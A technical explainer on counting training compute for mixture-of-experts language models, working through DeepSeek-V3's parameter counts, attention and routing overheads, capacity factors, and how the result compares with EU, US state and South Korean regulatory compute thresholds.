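# Counting training compute for mixture-of-experts and sparse models

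## Training compute, thresholds and how a mixture-of-experts model works

Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications used to train an AI model. Governments in the European Union, the United States and South Korea use it to decide which models fall under their rules for the most capable systems. Developers often do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers in the model that training adjusts. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of a word.

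The shortcut assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token, but many large models no longer do. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, layers hold many parallel sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token. For the same training run, the formula gives an answer 18 times as large if "the number of parameters" means all the stored parameters rather than those used on each token.

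### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed.

FLOP counts for the same calculation can differ by a factor of two. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in one step, and this multiply-add can be counted as one operation or two. *Estimation*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts it as two, to match the way chip makers report performance. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the sparse MoE layer, counts it as one when giving the computation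 needed to run a model, but as two when working out how fast the chips ran. The derivation below counts it as two.

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns n input numbers into m output numbers holds n × m weights, one for each pair of input and output. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each of the n inputs by its weight and adds up the products, which takes n multiplications and about n additions. All m outputs therefore take about 2 × n × m operations, or two per weight. The forward pass, in which the model processes a token and predicts the next one, runs through all such layers in turn, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

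The backward pass then works out how the weights should change. Starting from the error in the prediction, it moves through the layers in reverse and computes how much a small change in each number would have altered that error. Every layer needs two results here: the effect of its weights, which training uses to adjust them, and the effect of its inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Each result takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one. The backward pass thus costs four operations per weight, and the two passes together cost six. Over D training tokens the total is

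C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The formula usually goes by the name 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Epoch AI applies the same ratio of one to two between the forward and backward passes. D counts tokens processed, so a developer who goes through the same data twice has to count it twice.

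Suppose a developer trains a dense model, meaning one in which every token uses all the parameters. The model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 1 trillion tokens. The forward pass takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 4 × 10^9, for a total of 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Training on all 10^12 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

### What the formula leaves out

Each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to a greater width, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back. In the standard shape that Kaplan and colleagues describe, a model of width d has about 4d² weights per layer in attention and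 8d² in the feed-forward block, or 67 million and 134 million at a width of 4,096. The feed-forward block has two thirds of each layer's weights, so designers who want more parameters usually enlarge it.

Attention also compares tokens with one another, which takes some arithmetic that involves no weights. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text, and 6ND omits it. In the standard shape, the ratio of this arithmetic to the rest of the forward pass is the text length divided by 12d, where d is the model's width. With a width of 4,096 and texts of 4,096 tokens, the ratio is one twelfth, or about 8 per cent. At the same width, with texts of 131,072 tokens, the omitted part would be 2.7 times as large as everything the formula includes. Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained on texts of 1,024 tokens and could safely drop the term.

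Current training runs do use long texts, though often only for a small part of the run. DeepSeek-AI trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens throughout the main run, then on sequences of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens in two later phases of 1,000 steps each.

Two other omissions matter less. Updating the weights takes some extra operations per parameter, but this happens once per batch, and DeepSeek's batches grew to 15,360 sequences, or roughly 60 million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also left the embedding table out of N. This table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the chip looks up the right row without multiplying anything.

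### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer keeps the attention part but replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts. The experts usually have the same shape, but each has its own weights. A small network called the router, or gating network, selects which experts process each token.

A layer might have four experts and send each token to two of them. The router multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix to get one score per expert, say 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. It keeps the two highest scores and drops the others. A softmax function then turns the remaining scores into positive shares that sum to one, here 0.73 and 0.27. The token passes through the first two experts only, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's. The next token gets its own scores and may go to different experts, and each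 token is routed again at the next MoE layer.

Shazeer and colleagues write the general rule as

y = G(x)₁E₁(x) + G(x)₂E₂(x) + … + G(x)ₙEₙ(x)

where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the result of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the share that the router gives it. All but k of the shares are zero (k is two in the example above), and the chip can skip any expert whose share is zero.

The saving also applies to the backward pass. An expert that contributed nothing to a prediction had no effect on its error, so training doesn't compute changes to that expert's weights for that token. The six operations per weight apply only to the chosen experts. Epoch AI accordingly tells its estimators to count only the active experts in an MoE model, even though training eventually adjusts all the experts as different tokens go to different ones.

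Some designs add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a survey by Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that without shared experts, several experts tend to learn the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters. Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 routed ones, of which the router picks eight. The details differ slightly from the example above. The router scores each expert separately from zero to one, then rescales the eight selected experts' scores to sum to one. The layer adds the shared expert's output without weighting it.

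This design gives a model two parameter counts. Total parameters are all the weights the model stores, and active parameters are the weights used to process one token. The number of active parameters cannot be calculated from the share of experts in use alone. In DeepSeek-V3, a token passes through nine of the 257 experts in an MoE layer, or 3.5 per cent, but active parameters make up 5.5 per cent of the total. The share is higher because every token also uses the attention weights in all 61 layers and the ordinary feed-forward blocks in the first three.

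The gap between total and active parameters varies considerably between models. The table's figures come from the survey by Pan and colleagues, and the last column divides total by active parameters.

| Model | Date | Experts per MoE layer (routed + shared) | Used per token (routed + shared) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (Mistral AI) | April 2024 | 8 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 39 billion | 141 billion | 3.6 |
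| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 256 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 18 |
| Llama 4, larger version (Meta) | April 2025 | 128 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 17 billion | 400 billion | 24 |
| Qwen3, larger version (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 128 + 0 | 8 + 0 | 22 billion | 235 billion | 11 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 384 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 31 |
| gpt-oss, larger version (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 128 + 0 | 4 + 0 | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | 23 |

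Developers accept the extra complexity because it lets them add parameters while barely changing the arithmetic per token. Shazeer and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They held computation at about 8 million multiply-adds per word, kept four experts active and raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 24 per cent lower in the largest model than in ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation.

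They compared their large MoE models with the best earlier result on the same data. The earlier network had 151 million parameters and used 151 million multiply-adds per word, or one per parameter, as the derivation for dense models predicts. The MoE model that needed the least computation had 4.3 billion parameters and used 8.9 million multiply-adds per word, or about one for every 480 parameters. It predicted slightly better than the earlier network after the same number of passes through the data.

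### What depends on the count

Two training-compute thresholds help determine a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act itself sets the higher threshold, while the lower one comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

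Whether DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the higher threshold depends on which parameter count is used. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, which is below the threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP with total parameters, which is above it.

California, New York and South Korea all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and remains in force at the end of the year. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that developers above the threshold must publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and that the law also provides for reports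 of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The heaviest of these duties apply to companies with large revenues.

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold but is not yet in force. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers above the threshold to issue a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

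South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the science ministry included the 10^26 compute threshold in its legislative notice for the Act's implementing decree. Operators of systems at or above the threshold may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. The duties apply throughout 2026, but the ministry has promised a year's grace before it imposes fines.

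Congress could still change the American rules. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would limit what states can require of developers, but it too covers only those who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

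DeepSeek-V3 falls below 10^26 FLOP whether the formula uses active parameters or all stored parameters. A larger run of the same design could easily be disputed, because the model has 18 stored parameters for each active one. For any such run with an active-parameter estimate between about 5.5 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the estimate based on stored parameters would exceed 10^26.

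## Which parameters enter the formula

The formula counts only the parameters that a token passes through, because the chip skips unchosen experts in both the forward and backward passes. Each weight in a chosen expert requires the usual six operations per token.

To get from one token to the whole training run, take a layer whose experts have n weights each. If expert i processes Dᵢ tokens during training, it costs 6 × n × Dᵢ operations. Each of the D training tokens goes to k experts, so the token counts of all the experts in the layer add up to k × D. Together the experts cost

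6 × n × k × D

The number of experts has dropped out. It also makes no difference how the tokens spread across them. One expert could process a tenth of all tokens and another almost none, and the sum would stay the same as long as the experts are equal in size. (Uneven loads can make the chips do extra work, but the model's definition doesn't call for it.) Attention and the other common parts process every token, so they cost six operations per weight on all D tokens. Adding up all the layers gives

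C ≈ 6 × N_active × D

where N_active consists of k experts from each MoE layer plus all the weights that every token uses.

### One token or a whole batch

Definitions of active parameters often refer to a forward pass, which can mean a pass over one token or over a whole batch. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 study from Apple by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, describes active parameters as "the number of parameters used in every forward and backward pass". Training software runs each pass on a whole batch of tokens. Each token uses only a few experts, but different tokens choose different ones, so the batch as a whole uses nearly all of them.

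Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch uses. Let s be the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. Any one token misses a particular expert with probability 1 − 1/s. If tokens choose independently and every expert is equally likely, all b tokens in the batch miss it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. The share of experts that receive at least one token is therefore, on average,

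1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 routed experts for each token, so s is 32. One token uses 3 per cent of the routed experts, 10 tokens together use 27 per cent, and 100 tokens use 96 per cent. DeepSeek's largest batches held roughly 60 million tokens.

Expert choices for real tokens aren't independent. Tokens from the same text can concentrate in the same experts, so a hundred consecutive tokens might use fewer than 96 per cent of the experts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a small training penalty that guards against extreme cases. The concentration hardly matters over millions of tokens, especially as DeepSeek also adjusted the router after every batch to steer tokens away from overloaded experts.

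If N counted every parameter that a batch uses, it would include nearly all the stored parameters, and the compute estimate would be far too high. In a batch of 100 tokens with s = 32, the average expert processes about three tokens, so counting its parameters for all 100 would overstate its arithmetic by a factor of 32.

Erdil uses the batch formula to count how many weights the chip has to read from memory. The chip can read an expert's weights once and use them for every token sent there, so it only has to read the weights of experts that receive at least one token. For arithmetic, Erdil instead counts the parameters active for each token. D in the training compute formula is the number of tokens, so N has to be the number of parameters used per token.

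The weight update at the end of each batch involves all the stored parameters. But even at 20 operations per weight, DeepSeek-V3's update would take only about a millionth of the arithmetic needed to run one of its largest batches.

### Two published formulas

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, compared dense and MoE models at Meta and published the formula they used for training compute. For a dense model it is

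F_dense = 96 × T × l × h² × (1 + s/(6h) + V/(16lh))

where T is the number of training tokens, l the number of layers, h the width, V the size of the vocabulary and s, in this formula, the length of the training texts. The term with s covers the comparisons between tokens in attention, and the term with V covers the output layer.

A standard layer has 12h² weights, so the 96 stands for eight operations per weight instead of six. To save memory, the chip discards most of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. This amounts to a second forward pass, which adds the two extra operations.

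The MoE models in the study have an MoE layer in every second position and send each token to two experts. Their formula is

F_MoE = F_dense + 32 × T × l × h²

In half the layers, each token goes through two feed-forward blocks instead of the dense model's one. The additional block has 8h² weights, an average of 4h² per layer across the model. At eight operations per weight, this adds 32h² operations per layer for each token. The number of experts is not in the formula, as Artetxe and colleagues point out.

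Their largest MoE model has 512 experts in each MoE layer and 1.1 trillion parameters. The dense model with the same depth and width has 6.7 billion. On 300 billion tokens each, the formulas give 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the MoE model and 1.7 × 10^22 for the dense one. The MoE model therefore needs 30 per cent more compute, although it has about 160 times as many parameters. With 1,024 experts the model would store roughly twice as many parameters, and the formula would still give 2.2 × 10^22. Putting all 1.1 trillion parameters into 6ND gives 2.0 × 10^24, about 90 times as much.

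The repeated forward pass makes these figures hard to compare with others. The formula 6ND estimates the required operations, meaning the arithmetic that the model's definition requires for its training data. Meta's formulas are closer to the executed operations, meaning the arithmetic that the chips actually perform. Without the repeated pass, the figure for the largest MoE model falls from 2.2 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Anyone who takes a training total from a developer's paper needs to know whether it measures required or executed operations.

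Abnar and colleagues count six operations per weight and go through the model part by part. For a model of width d trained on texts of n tokens, with E active experts of standard size, each layer costs

6 × (4d² + 2nd + 12Ed²)

operations per token. The 4d² are the attention weights. Each expert has three matrices of d × 4d, which makes 12d². The middle term, 2nd, covers the comparisons between tokens and involves no weights. The output layer adds 6 × d × V once for the whole model. Only the router's cost depends on the total number of experts, and Abnar and colleagues drop it as negligible.

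They then divided this detailed count by 6 × N_active for models of many sizes. The ratio was close to one at every level of sparsity they tried, and it got closer as the models grew. This is because, in their formula, comparisons between tokens make up a smaller share of the arithmetic in wider models. With one active expert and texts of 2,048 tokens, these comparisons add 25 per cent to a layer's other arithmetic at a width of 1,024, but only 6 per cent at a width of 4,096.

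The check supports leaving out the small terms, at least for short texts. But because it compares one calculation with another, it can't reveal work that both miss.

### What counts as active in DeepSeek-V3

A weight belongs in the active count if it is used in a multiplication for every token, or for the tokens routed to its expert. Shared experts qualify, as do the ordinary feed-forward blocks in DeepSeek-V3's first three layers. The input embedding table doesn't, because using it is only a lookup, which Epoch AI counts as zero operations. The output layer is usually the same size, but it counts in full because the model multiplies its final vector by the whole table to score every token in the vocabulary. If a model uses a single table for both jobs, that table counts once.

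DeepSeek-V3's layer sizes let us check the published figures. Its vectors are 7,168 numbers wide and its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The online primer *DeepSeek V3* lists an inner width of 2,048 for each expert, so an expert's three matrices hold 44 million weights in total. The attention matrix dimensions in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply 187 million weights per layer. The table below assumes that the feed-forward block in each of the first three layers is as large as nine experts combined, the number each token uses in every later layer. The table's figures are in billions.

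| Part of the model | Stored parameters | Used per token | Training operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (58 layers) | 653.9 | 20.4 | 123 |
| Shared experts (58 layers) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Attention weights (61 layers) | 11.4 | 11.4 | 68 |
| Feed-forward blocks (first 3 layers) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Output layer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Input embedding table | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
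| Sum | 671.0 | 36.6 | 220 |

The sums match the published counts of 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. Including the input table would raise the active count only to 37.6 billion, but the table can matter much more in a small model. The smallest dense model that Artetxe and colleagues trained has 125 million parameters, 39 million of them in a single vocabulary table.

Shortcuts for counting active parameters can be off by more than that. Erdil's formula divides all the feed-forward weights by s and adds the attention and output weights. For DeepSeek-V3, where s is 32, it gives 33 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, because it treats the shared experts and the first three layers as if the router chose among them. Erdil warns that his setup needs changes for models with shared experts.

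DeepSeek also trained an extra module that predicts one token further ahead. The parts in the table already add up to 671 billion parameters, so the published counts seem to exclude this module. The finished model can run without the module, but training it used compute, so a full count of training compute should include it.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Simple reasons for DeepSeek V3 and R1 efficiencies* considers the overhead small, since the module adds only one layer to the existing 61. That is broadly right, but the overhead is more than one part in 61 because the module also scores the whole vocabulary a second time, which takes more multiplications than the layer itself. The layer and the scoring together take about 9 billion operations per token, or 4 per cent of the total.

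### DeepSeek's own count per token

Six operations for each of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters make 222 billion operations per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports about 250 billion operations per token for training on texts of 4,096 tokens. The difference of about 28 billion is roughly what the comparisons between tokens should require.

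DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer. For every earlier token in the text, each head multiplies 192 pairs of numbers to get a score, then multiplies another 128 numbers by a weight based on that score. At two operations per multiply-add, that makes 640 operations per head, or 5.0 million across all heads and layers, for each earlier token. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a token has about 2,048 earlier tokens on average, so attention adds about 10 billion operations per token to the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 31 billion. Adding the 220 billion in the table above gives about 250 billion operations per token.

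The match depends on counting, for each token, only its comparisons with earlier tokens. Abnar and colleagues count comparisons across the full text for every token, which would double the 31 billion and bring DeepSeek-V3's total to about 280 billion. The technical blog besthub.dev halves the comparisons in its count for DeepSeek-V3, as the calculation here does. Including the extra prediction module would raise the total to about 260 billion, so DeepSeek's figure probably leaves it out.

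Zhao and colleagues also report 155 billion operations per token for the older DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Six operations per active parameter would give 126 billion. The reported figure is 29 billion higher, almost the same gap as for DeepSeek-V3, and the two models use the same type of attention.

Their figure of 394 billion operations per token for Qwen-72B, a dense model, is harder to explain, because six operations for each of its 72 billion parameters already make 432 billion. Their figure of 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3 is better supported, since calculating from the layer sizes gives the same number, but it is rounded.

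### Attention weighs more when experts are sparse

Comparing tokens with one another takes the same number of operations however few experts the router picks. In DeepSeek-V3 it takes 31 billion operations per token. If the model sent every token through all its experts, these would add less than 1 per cent to about 4,000 billion other operations. With nine experts per layer, they add 14 per cent. A formula that leaves them out is therefore less accurate for DeepSeek-V3 than for a dense model of the same total size.

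Sparse experts only partly explain this. DeepSeek-V3's attention heads together also handle nearly three times as many numbers per comparison as those of a standard transformer of the same width. With standard heads, the comparisons would add about 5 per cent.

Designers can also choose how much computation to give to attention. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, trained MoE models in which the experts used between 0.2 and 1.5 times as much computation as attention, so attention's share of the two ranged from 83 down to 40 per cent. Based on the figures above, the ratio of expert to attention computation in DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.4. Much of attention's computation comes from its weights, which the active count includes, so the formula omits only the comparisons between tokens.

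Li and colleagues found that the best ratio rises with training compute, which would make attention a smaller share of larger models. The evidence is fairly weak. Their largest run used 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than DeepSeek-V3. When the best ratio in their data fell as compute rose, they attributed this to noise and used the next-best ratio instead, if the model's error differed by less than 0.001. Their trend is therefore smoother partly because of this selection.

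Text length matters more than any of these design choices. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to counting compute, treats the comparisons as a small correction for texts shorter than 12 times the model's width, or about 86,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3. By the count above, however, the comparisons take as much compute as everything else at about 29,000 tokens, so the guide's threshold is much too high for this model.

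Figures for running a finished model can't replace training figures. When DeepSeek-V3 generates text, it rearranges the attention calculation to save memory, which Erdil estimates roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention. Including that extra arithmetic in a training count would overstate the training compute.

### The whole training run

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in the main run. Multiplying by the operations per token gives the totals below.

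| What the count includes | Operations per token | Main training run |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Active parameters and comparisons between tokens (DeepSeek's figure) | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same, plus the extra prediction module | about 260 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All stored parameters | 4,026 billion | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two later phases, on longer texts, took more operations per token, roughly 470 billion at a length of 32,000 tokens and 1,200 billion at 128,000. But each phase lasted only 1,000 steps, so if the batches still held about 60 million tokens, the two together used about 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed took less than 0.2 per cent of the chip time.

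With everything included, the total is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a fifth more than the simple formula gives with active parameters, and well under half of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. At 260 billion operations per token, DeepSeek could have trained the model on about 38 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. If all stored parameters were counted, the model would have reached it after 2.5 trillion tokens.

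## Operations added by routing and by uneven expert loads

An MoE layer has to score its experts for every token, send the token to the chosen ones and handle some experts receiving far more tokens than others. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, scoring adds less than 1 per cent to the arithmetic. Sending tokens takes almost no arithmetic in some software, but in other software it can take more than half as much as the experts do. Some training methods reserve spare room in every expert for uneven loads, which can raise the arithmetic the chips perform by 60 per cent.

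### The cost of choosing experts

In DeepSeek-V3, the router in each MoE layer has a matrix of 7,168 × 256 weights, which is 1.8 million per layer and 106 million over the 58 MoE layers. All of these weights count as active because the router scores every expert for every token. They make up 0.3 per cent of the 37 billion active parameters.

The share can be much larger in other designs. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, put the training operations for one token in one MoE layer at

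18 × k × h × s + 14 × M × h

where k is the number of experts that the token uses, h the width of the model, s the inner width of an expert and M the number of experts in the layer. The first term covers the experts, at six operations for each of the 3 × h × s weights in an expert.

The second term covers routing. Six of the 14 operations belong to the router's matrix, which has M × h weights. The other eight are for moving tokens. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, assign two operations each to sending tokens to the experts, returning the results, and moving the gradients (the corrections computed in the backward pass) along the same two routes. They say the true number can be anywhere between 6 and 20, depending on the software. Wong and colleagues note that the overhead of moving tokens in their software depends on k rather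 than M, so a stricter count would include only the router's matrix.

Dividing the second term by the first gives the cost of routing relative to the experts. The width h cancels, which leaves

14 × M / (18 × k × s)

or M / (3 × k × s) for the router's matrix alone. Routing therefore matters when a layer has many experts and each token uses only a few narrow ones. The table applies both formulas to layer sizes that Wong and colleagues list. It leaves out shared experts, and the last two rows are small research models that they trained for comparison.

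| Model | Experts per layer (M) | Used per token (k) | Expert width (s) | Router's matrix, relative to experts | All routing at 14 operations, relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 16,384 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 512 | 10 | 512 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Research model | 128 | 4 | 32 | 33% | 78% |
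| Research model | 1,024 | 4 | 64 | 133% | 311% |

In the last model, scoring the experts takes more arithmetic than running them. The formula 6 × N_active × D counts the scoring if N_active includes the router's weights, but misses it if the estimator leaves those weights out as negligible, as Abnar and colleagues do.

Compute counts for current large models can safely leave out the router's operations. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 4,400 experts per layer, with the rest of its design unchanged, before the router's matrix added 5 per cent to the model's other arithmetic. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists MoE routers among the parts that developers may ignore, provided that all such approximations together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

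Designers have a reason to use more and smaller experts, because this can reduce a model's error for the same number of training tokens. Krajewski and colleagues found this by training over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. They split each expert into as many as 16 smaller ones and let each token use proportionally more of them, so the active parameters in the experts stayed the same. As the splitting got finer, the routing overhead eventually outweighed the gain. In a model with 7 million active parameters, splitting the experts eight ways gave the best result for a given training time, and splitting them 16 ways did worse.

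Krajewski and colleagues then extrapolated from these runs to find the best designs for much larger budgets, with 100 million to 1 trillion active parameters. For these designs, routing raises the compute total 4 to 12 per cent above 6ND. Eight fourteenths of that excess is for moving tokens, which some software does with almost no arithmetic, so the router's matrix alone adds roughly 2 to 5 per cent. The best designs would therefore come close to the 5 per cent limit or exceed it, depending on the software. The exact percentages are uncertain because the largest designs are thousands of times bigger than any model the researchers trained.

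Newer routers do less of this arithmetic. *MoRE* replaces the router's matrix with two thinner ones. The first compresses the token's vector to r numbers, and the second scores the experts from those numbers. With M experts and a width of h, the router has (M + h) × r weights instead of M × h. In one of Wong and colleagues' models, with 1,792 experts, a width of 512 and r = 64, this cuts the router from 918,000 weights to 147,000. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) also aims to reduce the computation needed to score each token against many small experts. For models with such routers, multiplying the width by the number of experts would overstate the routing arithmetic, by a factor of about six in the *MoRE* example.

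### Moving tokens to their experts

After the router assigns tokens to experts, the software has to collect each expert's tokens and later return the results to the right positions. One way is to keep an index of where each token goes and copy the vectors accordingly. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this approach in the company's training software, which reorders the tokens so that each expert's tokens are adjacent and sends them to the chips that hold the experts.

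Copying involves no additions or multiplications. The only arithmetic comes at the end, when the layer multiplies each expert's result by its share and adds the results up. This takes 2 × k × h operations per token in the forward pass, against 6 × k × h × s for the experts. The ratio is 1 to 3s, or about 1 to 6,000 in DeepSeek-V3. The effect on running time is much larger. NVIDIA reports that routing and reordering add about 9 per cent to a layer's running time even after optimisation.

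In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) moved tokens by matrix multiplication instead. They chose this method because they trained their 600-billion-parameter translation model on Google's TPU chips, and the chips and their software are built for matrix multiplication. The method divides each batch into groups of tokens and gives every expert a fixed number of slots per group. The software then builds a table with an entry for each token-slot pair, which is one if the token belongs in that slot and zero otherwise. Multiplying this table by the tokens' vectors puts each vector in its slot. The chip performs every multiplication in this step, although nearly all of them are by zero.

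The number of operations depends on the size of the table. To fill one slot in a group of S tokens, the chip goes through all S tokens for each of the h numbers in a vector, which takes 2 × S × h operations. Returning the results works the same way, with the router's shares in place of the 1s, and takes another 2 × S × h operations. Each slot therefore takes 4 × S × h operations in total.

The number of slots per token is f × k. Here f is the capacity factor, meaning the room reserved for each expert as a multiple of its share under perfectly even routing. Moving tokens thus takes 4 × f × k × S × h operations per token. GShard's experts have two matrices instead of three, so running them takes 4 × k × h × s operations per token in the forward pass. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

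f × S / s

Moving the tokens takes 16 per cent as much arithmetic as the experts when groups have 1,024 tokens, the capacity factor is 1.25 and the experts are 8,192 wide. If the experts are 2,048 wide, it takes 63 per cent, or 42 per cent if they have three matrices rather than two, as DeepSeek-V3's do. The ratio is slightly lower over a complete training step, because the table of ones and zeros isn't trained and so needs no gradient.

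Lepikhin and colleagues let each token use up to two experts and give each expert 2S/M slots per group. That is exactly the even share, so f is one and the ratio is S/s. Smaller groups add fewer operations. Reducing the groups from 1,024 tokens to 128 would lower the 63 per cent in the example to 8 per cent. But experts run out of slots more often in small groups.

### Reserved room, padding and dropped tokens

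Many training systems reserve a fixed amount of room for each expert, whether or not they move tokens by matrix multiplication. Pan and colleagues explain that the chips' limited memory makes some upper limit on an expert's load necessary. The capacity of an expert, in tokens, is

f × k × T / M

where T is the number of tokens in the batch or group. If more tokens choose an expert than it has room for, the extra ones skip it and usually continue to the next layer unchanged. These are called dropped tokens. If fewer tokens choose it, some slots stay empty, but the chip still multiplies their contents by the expert's weights. This is known as padding.

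Suppose that a router sends each of 1,024 tokens to one of eight experts, and the capacity factor is 1.25. An even share would be 128 tokens, so each expert has room for 160 and the layer has 1,280 slots. The router sends 300 tokens to one expert and about 103 to each of the others. The first expert processes 160 tokens and drops 140. The other seven process all of theirs, so the layer processes 884 tokens in total and the remaining 396 slots are padding.

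The next table repeats the calculation with other capacity factors. The last row shows the smallest factor that drops no tokens.

| Capacity factor | Slots per expert | Slots in the layer | Tokens processed | Tokens dropped | Empty slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1,024 | 852 | 172 | 172 |
| 1.25 | 160 | 1,280 | 884 | 140 | 396 |
| 1.5 | 192 | 1,536 | 916 | 108 | 620 |
| 2 | 256 | 2,048 | 980 | 44 | 1,068 |
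| 2.34 | 300 | 2,400 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,376 |

The number of slots depends only on the capacity factor. With a factor of 1.25, the chips would process 1,280 slots even if the router spread the tokens evenly, and 256 of them would be empty. The experts therefore perform f times the arithmetic that the formula gives, whatever their loads. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) calls a capacity factor of 2 common and points out that it leaves at least half the slots empty. Tokens can still be dropped at that factor, as the example shows.

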